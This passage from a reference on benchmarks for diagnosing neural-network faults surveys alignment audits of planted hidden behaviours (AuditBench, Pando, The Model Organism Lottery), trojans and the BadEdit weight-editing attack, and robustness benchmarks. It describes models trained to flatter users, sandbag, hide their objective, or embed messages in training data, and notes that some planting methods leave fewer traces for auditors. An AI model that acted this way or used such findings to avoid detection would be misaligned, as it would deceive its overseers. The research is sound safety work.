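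The builders added 2,778 clean networks with harmless variations, such as a different seed or training data order. They kept a clean network only if its performance was statistically indistinguishable from the original's. The benchmark took 54,850 training runs and about 27,000 GPU hours.

Jahan and colleagues also introduced a tool, DEFault++, which measures each component during training. It detected faults with an F1 score between 0.826 and 0.909 and did better than four earlier tools. Since half the networks are faulty, a program that always answered "faulty" would score 0.667. In a test with 21 developers, using DEFault++ raised the share of correct repairs from 57.1% to 83.3%.

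DEFault++'s detection scores come from combinations of model and task that were not in its training data, but that data did include the same models on other tasks and other models on the same tasks. It also included examples of the injected faults. The scores are good evidence that DEFault++ can recognise familiar mistakes in a familiar kind of network, but weaker evidence that it would recognise a mistake outside the 45 listed causes.

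## How are diagnosis tools tested on language models with hidden behaviours?

The faults in DEFault-bench lower a network's score on a language task, but a language model can have a fault that hardly affects such scores. For example, a chatbot might answer most questions well but favour Russia's interests whenever a user asks about foreign policy. A person can name the topic that triggers this behaviour, so it is a semantic fault, like a classifier's reliance on chest drains.

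There is no fixed test set to search for a language model's hidden behaviour. An engineer testing an X-ray classifier can search a collection of labelled images for groups of wrong answers, but a chatbot can receive any text, and many of its answers are neither right nor wrong. A slanted answer about a gas pipeline, for example, may look reasonable, and the slant may become clear only after many such answers. The tester has to invent the questions as well as judge the answers, and may never think to ask about a topic that would reveal the slant, such as foreign policy.

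Researchers call the search for hidden behaviours in a language model an alignment audit. They test audit tools on model organisms, which are language models trained to show a known problematic behaviour.

### Auditing games with people

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found it.

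A game like this tests whether real investigators can reach the right conclusion, but it is a poor way to compare tools. If each team had an even chance of success, three or more of the four would still succeed 31% of the time. The organisers can't get more data by rerunning the game with the same people, because they now know the answer. Testing each new tool requires new investigators, and suitable people are not always available.

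In another 2025 game, one team trained models to sandbag, meaning to do badly on purpose in tests of their abilities, and a second team tried to identify those models. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second team tried ten detection methods and none was reliable.

An AI agent can replace the human investigators. It can start each investigation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. Trenton Bricken and colleagues used an agent this way in 2025 with the model from the first game, but a tool that works on one model may not work on others.

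### The models in AuditBench

*AuditBench* provides 56 models for such agents to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues made the models by planting one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The table groups the behaviours by when they appear.

| When it appears | Planted behaviours |
|---|---|
| In most conversations | Flatters the user; encourages emotional attachment; promotes itself; becomes much more peppy as the conversation goes on |
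| On certain topics or tasks | Favours Russia's interests in policy discussions; expresses scepticism about specific AI laws; withholds information from users who might harm animals; defends the dignity of objects; agrees with users who are wrong; invents sources on AI safety; presents fake solutions to impossible programming problems; writes training rewards that a model could cheat |
| For certain audiences | Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback; embeds messages about AI welfare in text meant as training data |

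The builders planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other set on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a fictitious model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. After training, an instruction at the start of each conversation told the model that it was PRISM-4.

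Many of these models were too easy to investigate because they would describe their hidden behaviour. In an article on the first version of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models did this on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on 9%. The builders therefore gave every model either weaker or stronger further training against disclosure. This gives 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of this training.

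The builders also found a fault they had not planted, in which some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the 11,060 investigations they checked, almost always with models that had received the stronger training against disclosure. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer.

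Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The results below come from the corrected version, so they differ from those in the original release.

### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it has one extra tool. It has a budget of 25,000 tokens, makes ten guesses and investigates each model 16 times with each tool. Another language model decides whether any guess matches the planted behaviour.

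Three of the tools change how the agent gets text from the model:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer.
- User sampling makes the model write a message from the user instead of an answer.
- Text completion makes the model continue a piece of text outside the chat format.

Each of these tools also has a version in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts. The tool runs them all and gives the agent the results. All six versions are black-box tools.

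User sampling can reveal what kind of user a model saw in training. The agent rarely identified the models that give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback through plain chat, because it had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic. With the helper version of user sampling, the models produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models answered staff of different AI companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. Both models had the weaker training against disclosure.

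Another black-box tool, Petri, uses its own agent to talk to the suspect model in preset scenarios, many of which offer an opportunity for sabotage. The investigator can read the 50 conversations that look most worrying.

The white-box tools use the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders break the activations into features with short descriptions, such as "AI governance". The logit lens converts an intermediate layer's activations into predictions of the next word. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to shift the model's answers, for example towards honesty.

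### What the agent found

The table shows the share of investigations in which one of the ten guesses was right.

| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

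With the helper, the three best tools all beat plain chat by at least 16 percentage points, though their order is uncertain because the test covered only 14 behaviours. Without the helper, they were no better than plain chat, so most of their value came from trying many varied prompts at once.

These averages combine very different results for different types of model. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of investigations of document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure and 82.6% of those with the stronger training. Each of the four types has 14 models, so the method's overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. A buyer who doesn't know how a fault got into a model can't tell which of these rates to expect.

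The tools' average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type, document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, and 22.2% on the hardest, transcript-trained models with the stronger training. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

The white-box tools helped mainly on the easiest type of model, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on transcript-trained models with the weaker training, and lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points on both types with the stronger training.

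This surprised some readers, because the models were trained not to disclose the information when prompted, which might be expected to hurt black-box tools more than white-box ones. A commenter on the article by Sheshadri and colleagues called the result a meaningful reason to doubt that current interpretability methods help with audits. Another agreed but argued that the result reflects these particular tools more than white-box methods in general, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible. The second reading seems fairer because the comparison covers only five white-box tools, but the result still doesn't show that white-box tools have an advantage.

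AuditBench's success rates also do not measure false alarms, because every model the agent investigates has a planted behaviour and the agent is instructed to find one.

### The gap between evidence and conclusions

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each tool output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in these tests gave the agent little help. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

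Agents often underused helpful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Some tools also distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with plain chat, and in half of these runs it spent those questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model would try to preserve itself. Honesty steering often made models claim misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. On the easiest type of model, honesty steering lowered the success rate by 11 points and Petri by 5.

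Even with good evidence, the agent might not guess the hidden behaviour. For one model that was sceptical of AI laws, sparse autoencoders listed features about AI governance and criticism of government. The agent asked the model about AI policy and noticed that it opposed regulation of AI but not of other industries. It identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders, compared with 1 of 16 with plain chat.

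On a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, the same tool listed a relevant feature, one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The feature pointed to programming but not to impossible problems, and a model with this fault can look normal on problems that have solutions.

A judge who already knows the answer would probably accept both lists of features as useful evidence, so a developer who relied on that judge could overestimate how much the tool helps an investigator. But the agent's score also depends on its ability, since a stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence. Benchmarks should report both the judge's score and the agent's, because a tool that reveals nothing needs a different fix from one whose output is hard to interpret.

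Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The builders trained each behaviour into the model directly, and such narrow training may leave clearer traces in the activations than gradual development would. The unlisted-fault problem also applies, because the models kept Llama's own quirks. The main results all come from one base model.

### Pando and the value of looking inside

When an agent with a white-box tool succeeds on AuditBench, the tool may have revealed something that the model's answers could not, or it may only have prompted the agent to ask a better question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that the agent can often get the hidden information directly from the model. They built a benchmark that controls how much the model's answers reveal.

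Each model in *Pando* answers yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a car. The question lists ten fields, including the brand, colour, mileage and price. The answer follows a decision tree, a rule that checks one field after another. For example, the answer might be yes for new cars under $40,000 and used cars under $15,000. Each tree uses between one and four fields, and the builders know which ones.

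They trained 720 small models, based on Gemma 2 2B from Google, and kept only those that followed their rule more than 95% of the time. The models fall into three equal groups according to how they explain their answers:

- Models with no explanation were trained only to answer yes or no.
- Models with true explanations were also trained to name the fields that decided the answer.
- Models with false explanations were trained to name fields that played no part in it.

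The investigator sees the investigated model's answers to ten questions and the output of at most one tool. One language model uses this information to guess the rule, and another applies the guess to 90 new questions. The score is the share of these answers that match the investigated model's. Unlike in AuditBench, the investigator cannot choose its own questions, so a tool cannot help it ask better ones. The table shows the average scores.

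| Information beyond the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

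When the explanations were true, asking for them worked better than any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, the two gradient methods did best. The simple gradient method measures how strongly a small change to each field would shift the model's answer between yes and no, and RelP is a refined version of it. RelP added 4.7 points when there was no explanation and 3.7 when the explanation was false. The other white-box tools made almost no difference or slightly lowered the score.

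A gain of 4 or 5 points is fairly small. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that used only the ten answers and the assumption that the rule was a decision tree. It scored 77.1% with no explanation and 78.5% with a false one, so knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as the gradient methods did, though someone investigating a real model would not know that form.

RelP was better at finding the right fields than at recovering the whole rule. For models with no explanation, the F1 score for naming the fields rose from 61.6% to 78.4%. When the rule used four fields, the F1 score rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy on new questions rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A four-field tree has 15 branching points, many with their own thresholds, and ten answers are too few to work them all out.

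The researchers also examined why the other tools failed. They used each tool to score every field, then measured what accounted for the variation in the scores. Whether a field was part of the model's rule accounted for about 56% of the variation with RelP, but only 2% with the logit lens. With the logit lens, the identity of the field accounted for 47%. The logit lens might therefore give "brand" a high score in every model, whether or not the model's rule used it.

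Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any white-box tool can add:

*0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)*

Here I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer to a new question, beyond what the question, the ten known answers and the explanation already give. It is measured in nats, a unit similar to bits. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. The formula assumes that the investigator uses all its information perfectly. A real investigator can do worse with a tool than without it, as AuditBench shows.

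The ground truth in *Pando* is exact because the task is artificial. The fields have clear labels, the rules are short and the models are small. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail under such favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is plausible but uncertain, because training a model only to answer yes or no may make its internals unusual. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that retraining some of these models differently changed the tools' results.

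### Newer tools on AuditBench

Three newer tools use the fact that the AuditBench models are altered copies of a known model. One is the introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. Shenoy and colleagues trained it on about 600 altered copies of Llama with known behaviours, so that it would work on copies outside the training set. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of investigations with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool.

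These figures probably come from the benchmark's earlier version, since the best of the older tools scores 58.0% in the corrected one, so it is unclear whether the adapter would still score highest.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on models from the two auditing games. On a copy of the model that exploited reward models, the adapter raised the number of planted behaviours revealed from 2 to 16, out of 52. But none of the model's answers mentioned the objective that connected these behaviours, so an engineer would not have learned their common cause.

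The adapter mentioned some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its reports on the sandbagging models and in 15.8% of its reports on similar AuditBench models that do not sandbag. This is a useful hint where earlier methods found nothing, but false alarms are too common for a single report to establish whether a model sandbags.

The adapter was also less useful for diagnosing faults that were already in the model it was trained on. In a test, it described two behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added later, but in only 8% and 10% when they were there from the start.

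Another approach compares an altered model with the original. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a white-box method that keeps only the strongest part of the change in the weights. It did much better than earlier tools on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained ones, which are the harder half of the benchmark. The paper also describes a black-box method that compares the two models' word probabilities, and reports that this method did equally well and could work without the original model.

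Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test whether a model learns a suspected behaviour unusually easily. They train a small part of the model on examples of that behaviour and calculate

*recovered share = behaviour score after training part of the adapter ÷ score after training all of it*

where the adapter is a set of added weights, as in the previous tool. A high share suggests that the behaviour was already there. Training 10% to 20% of the adapter separated seven AuditBench models from the original most clearly, even though the examples were only related to the planted behaviours.

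These were smaller versions of the AuditBench models, based on Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their planted behaviours clearly compared with the original model, so the method may work less well on models with weaker faults.

The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6 35B sometimes outputs false claims to have run code, but only on prompts that are hard to find. After training on 5% of the adapter, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model.

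As with TCAV, an engineer can use this method only to test for a behaviour they already suspect, because they have to collect examples of it first. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

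## Does the way a fault is planted decide which tools find it?

Fine-tuning a chatbot on thousands of invented documents that give false advice about baking cakes may shift its activations towards baking on every topic, even when the input is about football. A tool that detects this shift can report "baking" without identifying the false advice. If the model had instead picked up the same advice from a few web pages in its original training, the shift might not occur and the tool might find nothing.

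A tool that depends on traces of planting can still help a buyer who wants to know whether somebody has tampered with a model, because those traces are what the buyer is looking for. But it can't detect faults that arise by themselves, because they have no such traces.

### Trojans in new and pretrained networks

TrojAI's builders trained networks from scratch whenever they could, because random starting weights produce more varied networks. Trojans were easier to find in networks that shared a starting model, but this did not help all detectors equally. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis suited fine-tuned networks, while trigger inversion worked better on networks trained from scratch.

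This comparison was not controlled, because the type of network changed along with the method of planting faults. The builders fine-tuned mainly where training from scratch was impractical, as with all the large language models.

Fine-tuning is still a realistic way to plant a trojan. An attacker could download a public model, add a trojan and upload the result under a similar name, and a careful buyer might find the original for comparison. Attackers can also edit a model's weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which does this to language models using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions. Its trojans often work nearly 100% of the time. A detector that has learned to recognise fine-tuning might miss such an edit, so a benchmark should include trojans planted by each method.

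### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how much fine-tuning on a narrow topic reveals. They ran the original and altered versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and calculated, for each of the first five tokens,

*trace = average of (activation in the altered model − activation in the original)*

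The researchers then read the trace in two ways. One method translates it into words, and between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. The other adds a multiple of the trace to the model's activations while it writes, which makes its answers resemble that data. For example, a model trained on false baking facts began a cake recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

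Of the 33 models tested, 20 had learned false facts from invented documents. The others gave harmful advice, preferred cats or hid a secret word. An AI agent that saw the traces and could send the models five prompts identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that had 50 prompts but no traces did so in 39% of cases.

The agent was much worse at identifying the details. It scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without traces. For a model with false facts, naming the topic was enough for a grade of 2, which counted as identifying the broad aim. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned on accurate baking advice. If a tool reports "baking" for both this model and one with false facts about baking, it has found the topic of the training data but not the fault.

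Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always giving text about cakes a higher probability. To test this, they replaced the part of the altered model's activations that lay along the trace with the original model's values. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

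Broad training left far weaker traces, and fine-tuning a model to be a general chatbot left few or none. A tool that relies on traces might therefore miss a fault the model acquired that way.

Mixing ordinary web text into the narrow data also weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 invented documents reduced them substantially, and with 40,000 ordinary texts the agents' average grade was no higher than 2. But in one model, Llama 3.2 1B, the extra text also weakened the false beliefs. A tool may fail on such a model because the fault is weaker, so a fair comparison has to keep the fault equally strong.

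### The same behaviour from different recipes

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, made that comparison. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small language models: giving false baking advice, favouring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used three kinds of training data:

- Transcripts show the model conversations that contain the behaviour.
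- Documents describe the behaviour or contain the false facts.
- Preference pairs show a better and a worse answer, and the training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. The usual method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

They used each kind with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In a seventh recipe, they built the behaviour into the preference data for a model's general chatbot training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. They also trained 96 "students" that learned the behaviour from the answers of another model, the "teacher". Most of the teachers were made with the seven recipes, and no student had the same base model as its teacher.

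For each behaviour, the researchers adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Most rates were within 6 percentage points of the rate for the seventh recipe. The table shows how often an investigator identified the behaviour using an activation oracle, the tool that describes a model's activations in words.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|
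| Direct training, average of all recipes | 41.1% |
| Direct training, built into the general chatbot training | 10.8% |
| Learned from a teacher trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Learned from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Learned from a teacher trained on separate preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Learned from a teacher with the behaviour built into its general training | 4.8% |

A developer who tested the tool only on students of preference-trained teachers would conclude that it hardly works, while one who tested it only on typical directly trained models would find it fairly useful, even though both would be testing the same behaviours at similar strengths. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training is easier to detect partly because the training texts have an unnatural style. A student may not pick up that style, because it learns from its teacher's ordinary answers.

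No recipe was consistently the easiest, because the ranking changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. Changing how the researchers generated the submarine examples also changed the results, but shuffling the training data made little difference to the baking models.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect either. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it substantially lowered the success rate in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the earlier finding that mixing hides the traces, possibly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour equally strong. They also used different tools and training data, so the cause is uncertain.

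The low scores on students show that a model can have the same behaviour but give a tool much less evidence of it. They do not prove that students resemble models with natural faults. The models were also small, with about a billion weights each, and none of the behaviours was dangerous.

### Checking the whole model

Planting a fault can also damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues propose and measure three criteria for the training. It should install the behaviour, preserve the model's general abilities and keep its outputs natural.

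| Criterion | Measurement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour installed | How often the model shows the behaviour with the trigger present, and with it removed | Must be high with the trigger and low without it |
| Abilities kept | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and quality of answers on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions | Model's result ÷ original's result, up to 1 |
| Natural reasoning | How often a language model can tell the model's written reasoning from the original's | 2 × (1 − share identified correctly), up to 1 |
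| Natural activations | Share of the words decoded from the trace that relate to the planted behaviour | 1 − that share |

For models in a specialised field, they also compare accuracy on questions from that field.

The first criterion requires both measurements because a model that recommends a low dose to every patient would appear biased against one group if the builders tested it only on that group.

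The researchers applied these criteria to 80 of the *Pando* models that answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. The models followed their rules, but their chat quality was 86% of the original model's and their reasoning score was 0.47. The researchers then retrained each model on the same rule with DPO. This raised chat quality to about 94% and the reasoning score to about 0.88, and the new models still followed their rules at least 95% of the time. The damage therefore came from the original training method rather than the rules.

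They next reran nine methods for working out the rules, including two baselines that did not look inside the model, and tested whether each method's success improved most on the models that had recovered most. After allowing for the depth of the rule, changes in the four scores for abilities and naturalness explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement. The logit lens tended to improve more on models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered more. Circuit tracing showed a weaker relationship that depended on individual models, and the other seven methods showed no reliable relationship.

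In one model that the researchers examined closely, the logit lens's accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.76 after retraining. Car brands, which mattered most in the model's rule, also became more prominent in the output. Such changes are hard to judge from single runs. Five runs of RelP on another model gave accuracies from 0.47 to 0.87, so the researchers ran each method five times and averaged the middle three results.

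Among the 80 original models, nearly every method did better on those with better general abilities, because these tended to have simpler rules. Simple rules are easier to guess, and planting them does less damage to a model's general abilities. A baseline that saw only ten of the model's yes-or-no answers showed the same pattern, even though a model's chat quality cannot affect how easy those answers are to interpret. None of these correlations remained significant after controlling for how well any single field could predict the answers.

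Wang and colleagues also examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens revealed more about models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Most of this correlation came from differences between recipes. Models trained with DPO kept more of their abilities and were easier to read when the logit lens had no original model for comparison. But activation oracles got some of their lowest scores when a behaviour was built into the general preference training, so a recipe that makes a fault easier for one tool to find can make it harder for another.

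### Averaging weights to limit the damage

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO, followed by averaging the altered model with the original:

*merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights*

Setting q to 1 keeps the altered model, and setting it to 0 restores the original. The builder looks for a value in between that keeps the planted behaviour but undoes most of the damage from the training.

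They tested this on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three medical biases. The biases make the model favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. In one model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong. At 0.6 or below, the bias was too weak to meet the researchers' requirement.

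Averaging models had a fairly small benefit. The best average score for abilities and naturalness rose from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, and by 0.005 or less for the other two biases. Many merged models also lost too much of the bias. Only 58 of 315 met the requirements for the planted behaviour, compared with 34 of 72 unmerged DPO models, so a builder has to test each merged model again.

The researchers advise against mixing in general chat data unless there is another reason for it. Mixing made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the model's solutions to maths problems contained bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The unmixed medical models already had almost no readable traces in their activations, so there was little for mixing to remove. A builder should therefore measure the traces before trying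 to remove them.

### Do better models make better tests?

An AI agent then investigated 163 models that had one of the medical biases. For each one, it started with ten of the model's answers and could ask its own questions, with or without a white-box tool. A second language model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5.

The type of bias made a large difference. The race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest, probably because models that gave the biased answer cited the patient's race in their reasoning 79% of the time but the patient's age only 9% of the time. All three white-box tools helped with the race bias, but honesty steering lowered the average grade by 0.21 with the age bias.

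In one case, a steered answer mentioned lithium, a drug that did not appear in the question. The agent then investigated whether the model favoured lithium for bipolar disorder and never tested the patient's age.

The evidence is mixed for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their quality scores predict how visible a planted bias will be. They compared five scores with the agent's success for three biases and four sets of tools. Of the 60 correlations, only one remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The scores correlated more strongly with the raw evidence, such as bias-related words in a tool's output, but the direction varied. Better chat quality was associated with more visible evidence of the race bias and less visible evidence of the other two.

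A good score therefore shows that planting the fault did little measurable damage, but not how hard the fault will be to find. The researchers acknowledge that the scores could also mislead if builders trained models specifically to do well on them.

### Do planted faults set a minimum standard?

The usual defence of planted faults is that a tool that misses them is unlikely to find natural ones. This assumes that planting a fault never makes it harder for the tool to find.

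If planting a fault leaves traces that help tools find it, a tool that still fails gives little reason to trust it. Failure is weaker evidence against a tool when planting damages the model. The logit lens added almost nothing on the original *Pando* models, but the results after retraining suggest that damage to those models may have caused some of this failure. The evidence for this is only a correlation.

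A good score on one recipe does not guarantee a minimum score on another. Activation oracles succeeded on 41.1% of directly trained models but on 16.3% of students. Traces can also change which tool looks best. Suppose one tool finds 90% of faults that leave traces and 10% of those that don't, while another finds 50% of both. A benchmark of narrowly trained models would rank the first tool higher, although the second would be far more useful for natural faults.

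The defence therefore works only for failures, and only if the fault is active and the model is otherwise undamaged. This also affects *AuditBench*, where tools did much better on document-trained models than on transcript-trained ones. *AuditBench* varied the training recipe, which revealed the difference, but did not match the strength of the behaviours across recipes, so the difference may come partly from stronger faults and partly from traces of the training.

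### What a benchmark should report

These results suggest several checks beyond proof that the fault is active. The list is this reference's own synthesis.

| What to report | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The starting model, the planting recipe and whether tools can use the starting model | A tool may work only by comparing two models |
| How often the behaviour appears with the trigger, without it and in the starting model | One recipe may look harder only because its fault is weaker |
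| General abilities compared with the starting model | A tool may fail because planting damaged the model |
| How easily a judge can recognise the altered model's ordinary outputs | Training may have left an obvious style |
| Results on a control trained on the same topic without the fault | A tool may detect the topic of the training data |
| Separate results for each recipe, including at least one that leaves few traces | An average may hide complete failure on some models |
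| Results from a baseline that sees only the model's answers | Some faults may simply be easier to guess |

Each recipe should plant the same behaviours. Otherwise, a difference in tools' results between recipes could come from the faults themselves. Student models are a practical choice for the recipe that leaves few traces, because training them takes much less computing than repeating a model's general training and does not require the original data.

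None of these checks can prove that a planted fault resembles a natural one. Builders also need faults that nobody planted, such as Qwen3.6's false claims to have run code, which Kane and colleagues studied. A benchmark could use several methods to plant the same behaviour in a similar model, then compare each tool's results on the planted versions with its results on the natural fault. If a tool found every planted version but missed the natural one, its score would probably be due to the effects of planting.

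## How do these benchmarks compare with robustness benchmarks in coverage and realism?

Robustness benchmarks consist of difficult inputs on which ordinary networks fail, so they are an obvious place to look for faults that nobody planted. But they only score networks, and testing a diagnosis tool also requires a record of what is wrong with each network.

### What the main robustness benchmarks measure

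Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which tests image classifiers on damaged pictures. They applied 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier:

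*corruption error = sum of the network's error rates at the five severities ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities*

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Its scores on individual corruptions ranged from 57 for changes in brightness to 89 for a blur like that of frosted glass.

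A network can do well on this measure just by being accurate in general. ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of the undamaged pictures and AlexNet 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compared how much each network's error rate rose when the pictures were damaged. By that measure, robustness had not improved from AlexNet to ResNet and may have declined. The rise in error matters more for diagnosis, because a fault makes a network do worse on some inputs than on others.

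RobustBench covers adversarial changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set a fixed limit on how far an attack may change each picture and measured

*robust accuracy = pictures classified correctly that no attack can change to a wrong answer ÷ all pictures*

RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. A stronger attack might succeed on more images, so the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. RobustBench excludes some kinds of network, such as those that answer partly at random, because they can make standard attacks fail without being more robust. It also ranks networks on common image corruptions and provides more than 80 of the networks for others to use.

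Other benchmarks use real photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, by downloading pictures of 200 kinds of object and removing every one that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, for example. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classified about 2% of the full set of 7,500 pictures correctly, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%.

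*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the training and test data come from different places, times or groups of people. A tumour classifier was right 93.2% of the time at the hospitals in its training data but 70.3% at a new one. A filter for abusive comments was right 92.2% of the time overall but 56.0% on the demographic group where it did worst.

Pictures from a new place may also be harder for any network. One WILDS dataset contains photographs of wheat fields, with training pictures from Europe and test pictures from North America, and wheat is harder to detect where it grows densely. To check for this, Koh and colleagues compared a network trained only on the European pictures with one trained on pictures from both continents, testing both on the same North American pictures. The first scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%, so most or all of the 13.7-point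 gap came from the lack of North American training pictures rather than the difficulty of the test pictures.

### Where the scores stand now

| Benchmark and measure | Early result | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, corruption error (lower is better) | 76.7 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | About 2% | 89.0% |
| RobustBench on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 66.56% | 75.28% |
| WILDS wildlife cameras, F1 score on new cameras | 31.0 | 46 |

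The recent ImageNet results come from *DINOv3* (2025), a paper that compares several large image models. The DINOv3 model did best on ImageNet-C. It learned from unlabelled pictures, and the researchers then trained a simple classifier on its output. Another model, PEcore, did best on ImageNet-A and scored 80.2% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that vary an object's pose, background and viewpoint. Researchers still use ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as standard tests, for example in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026).

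PEcore's ImageNet-A score is close to the human estimate, which makes the dataset less useful as a source of failures. PEcore misclassifies about 825 of the 7,500 pictures, and people might misclassify some of those too.

Progress on adversarial changes has been slower. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the top robust accuracy rose by less than nine percentage points after 2021. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) also compared 186 RobustBench networks with similar networks that had no adversarial training. The RobustBench networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on ordinary pictures, depending on the dataset and type of attack.

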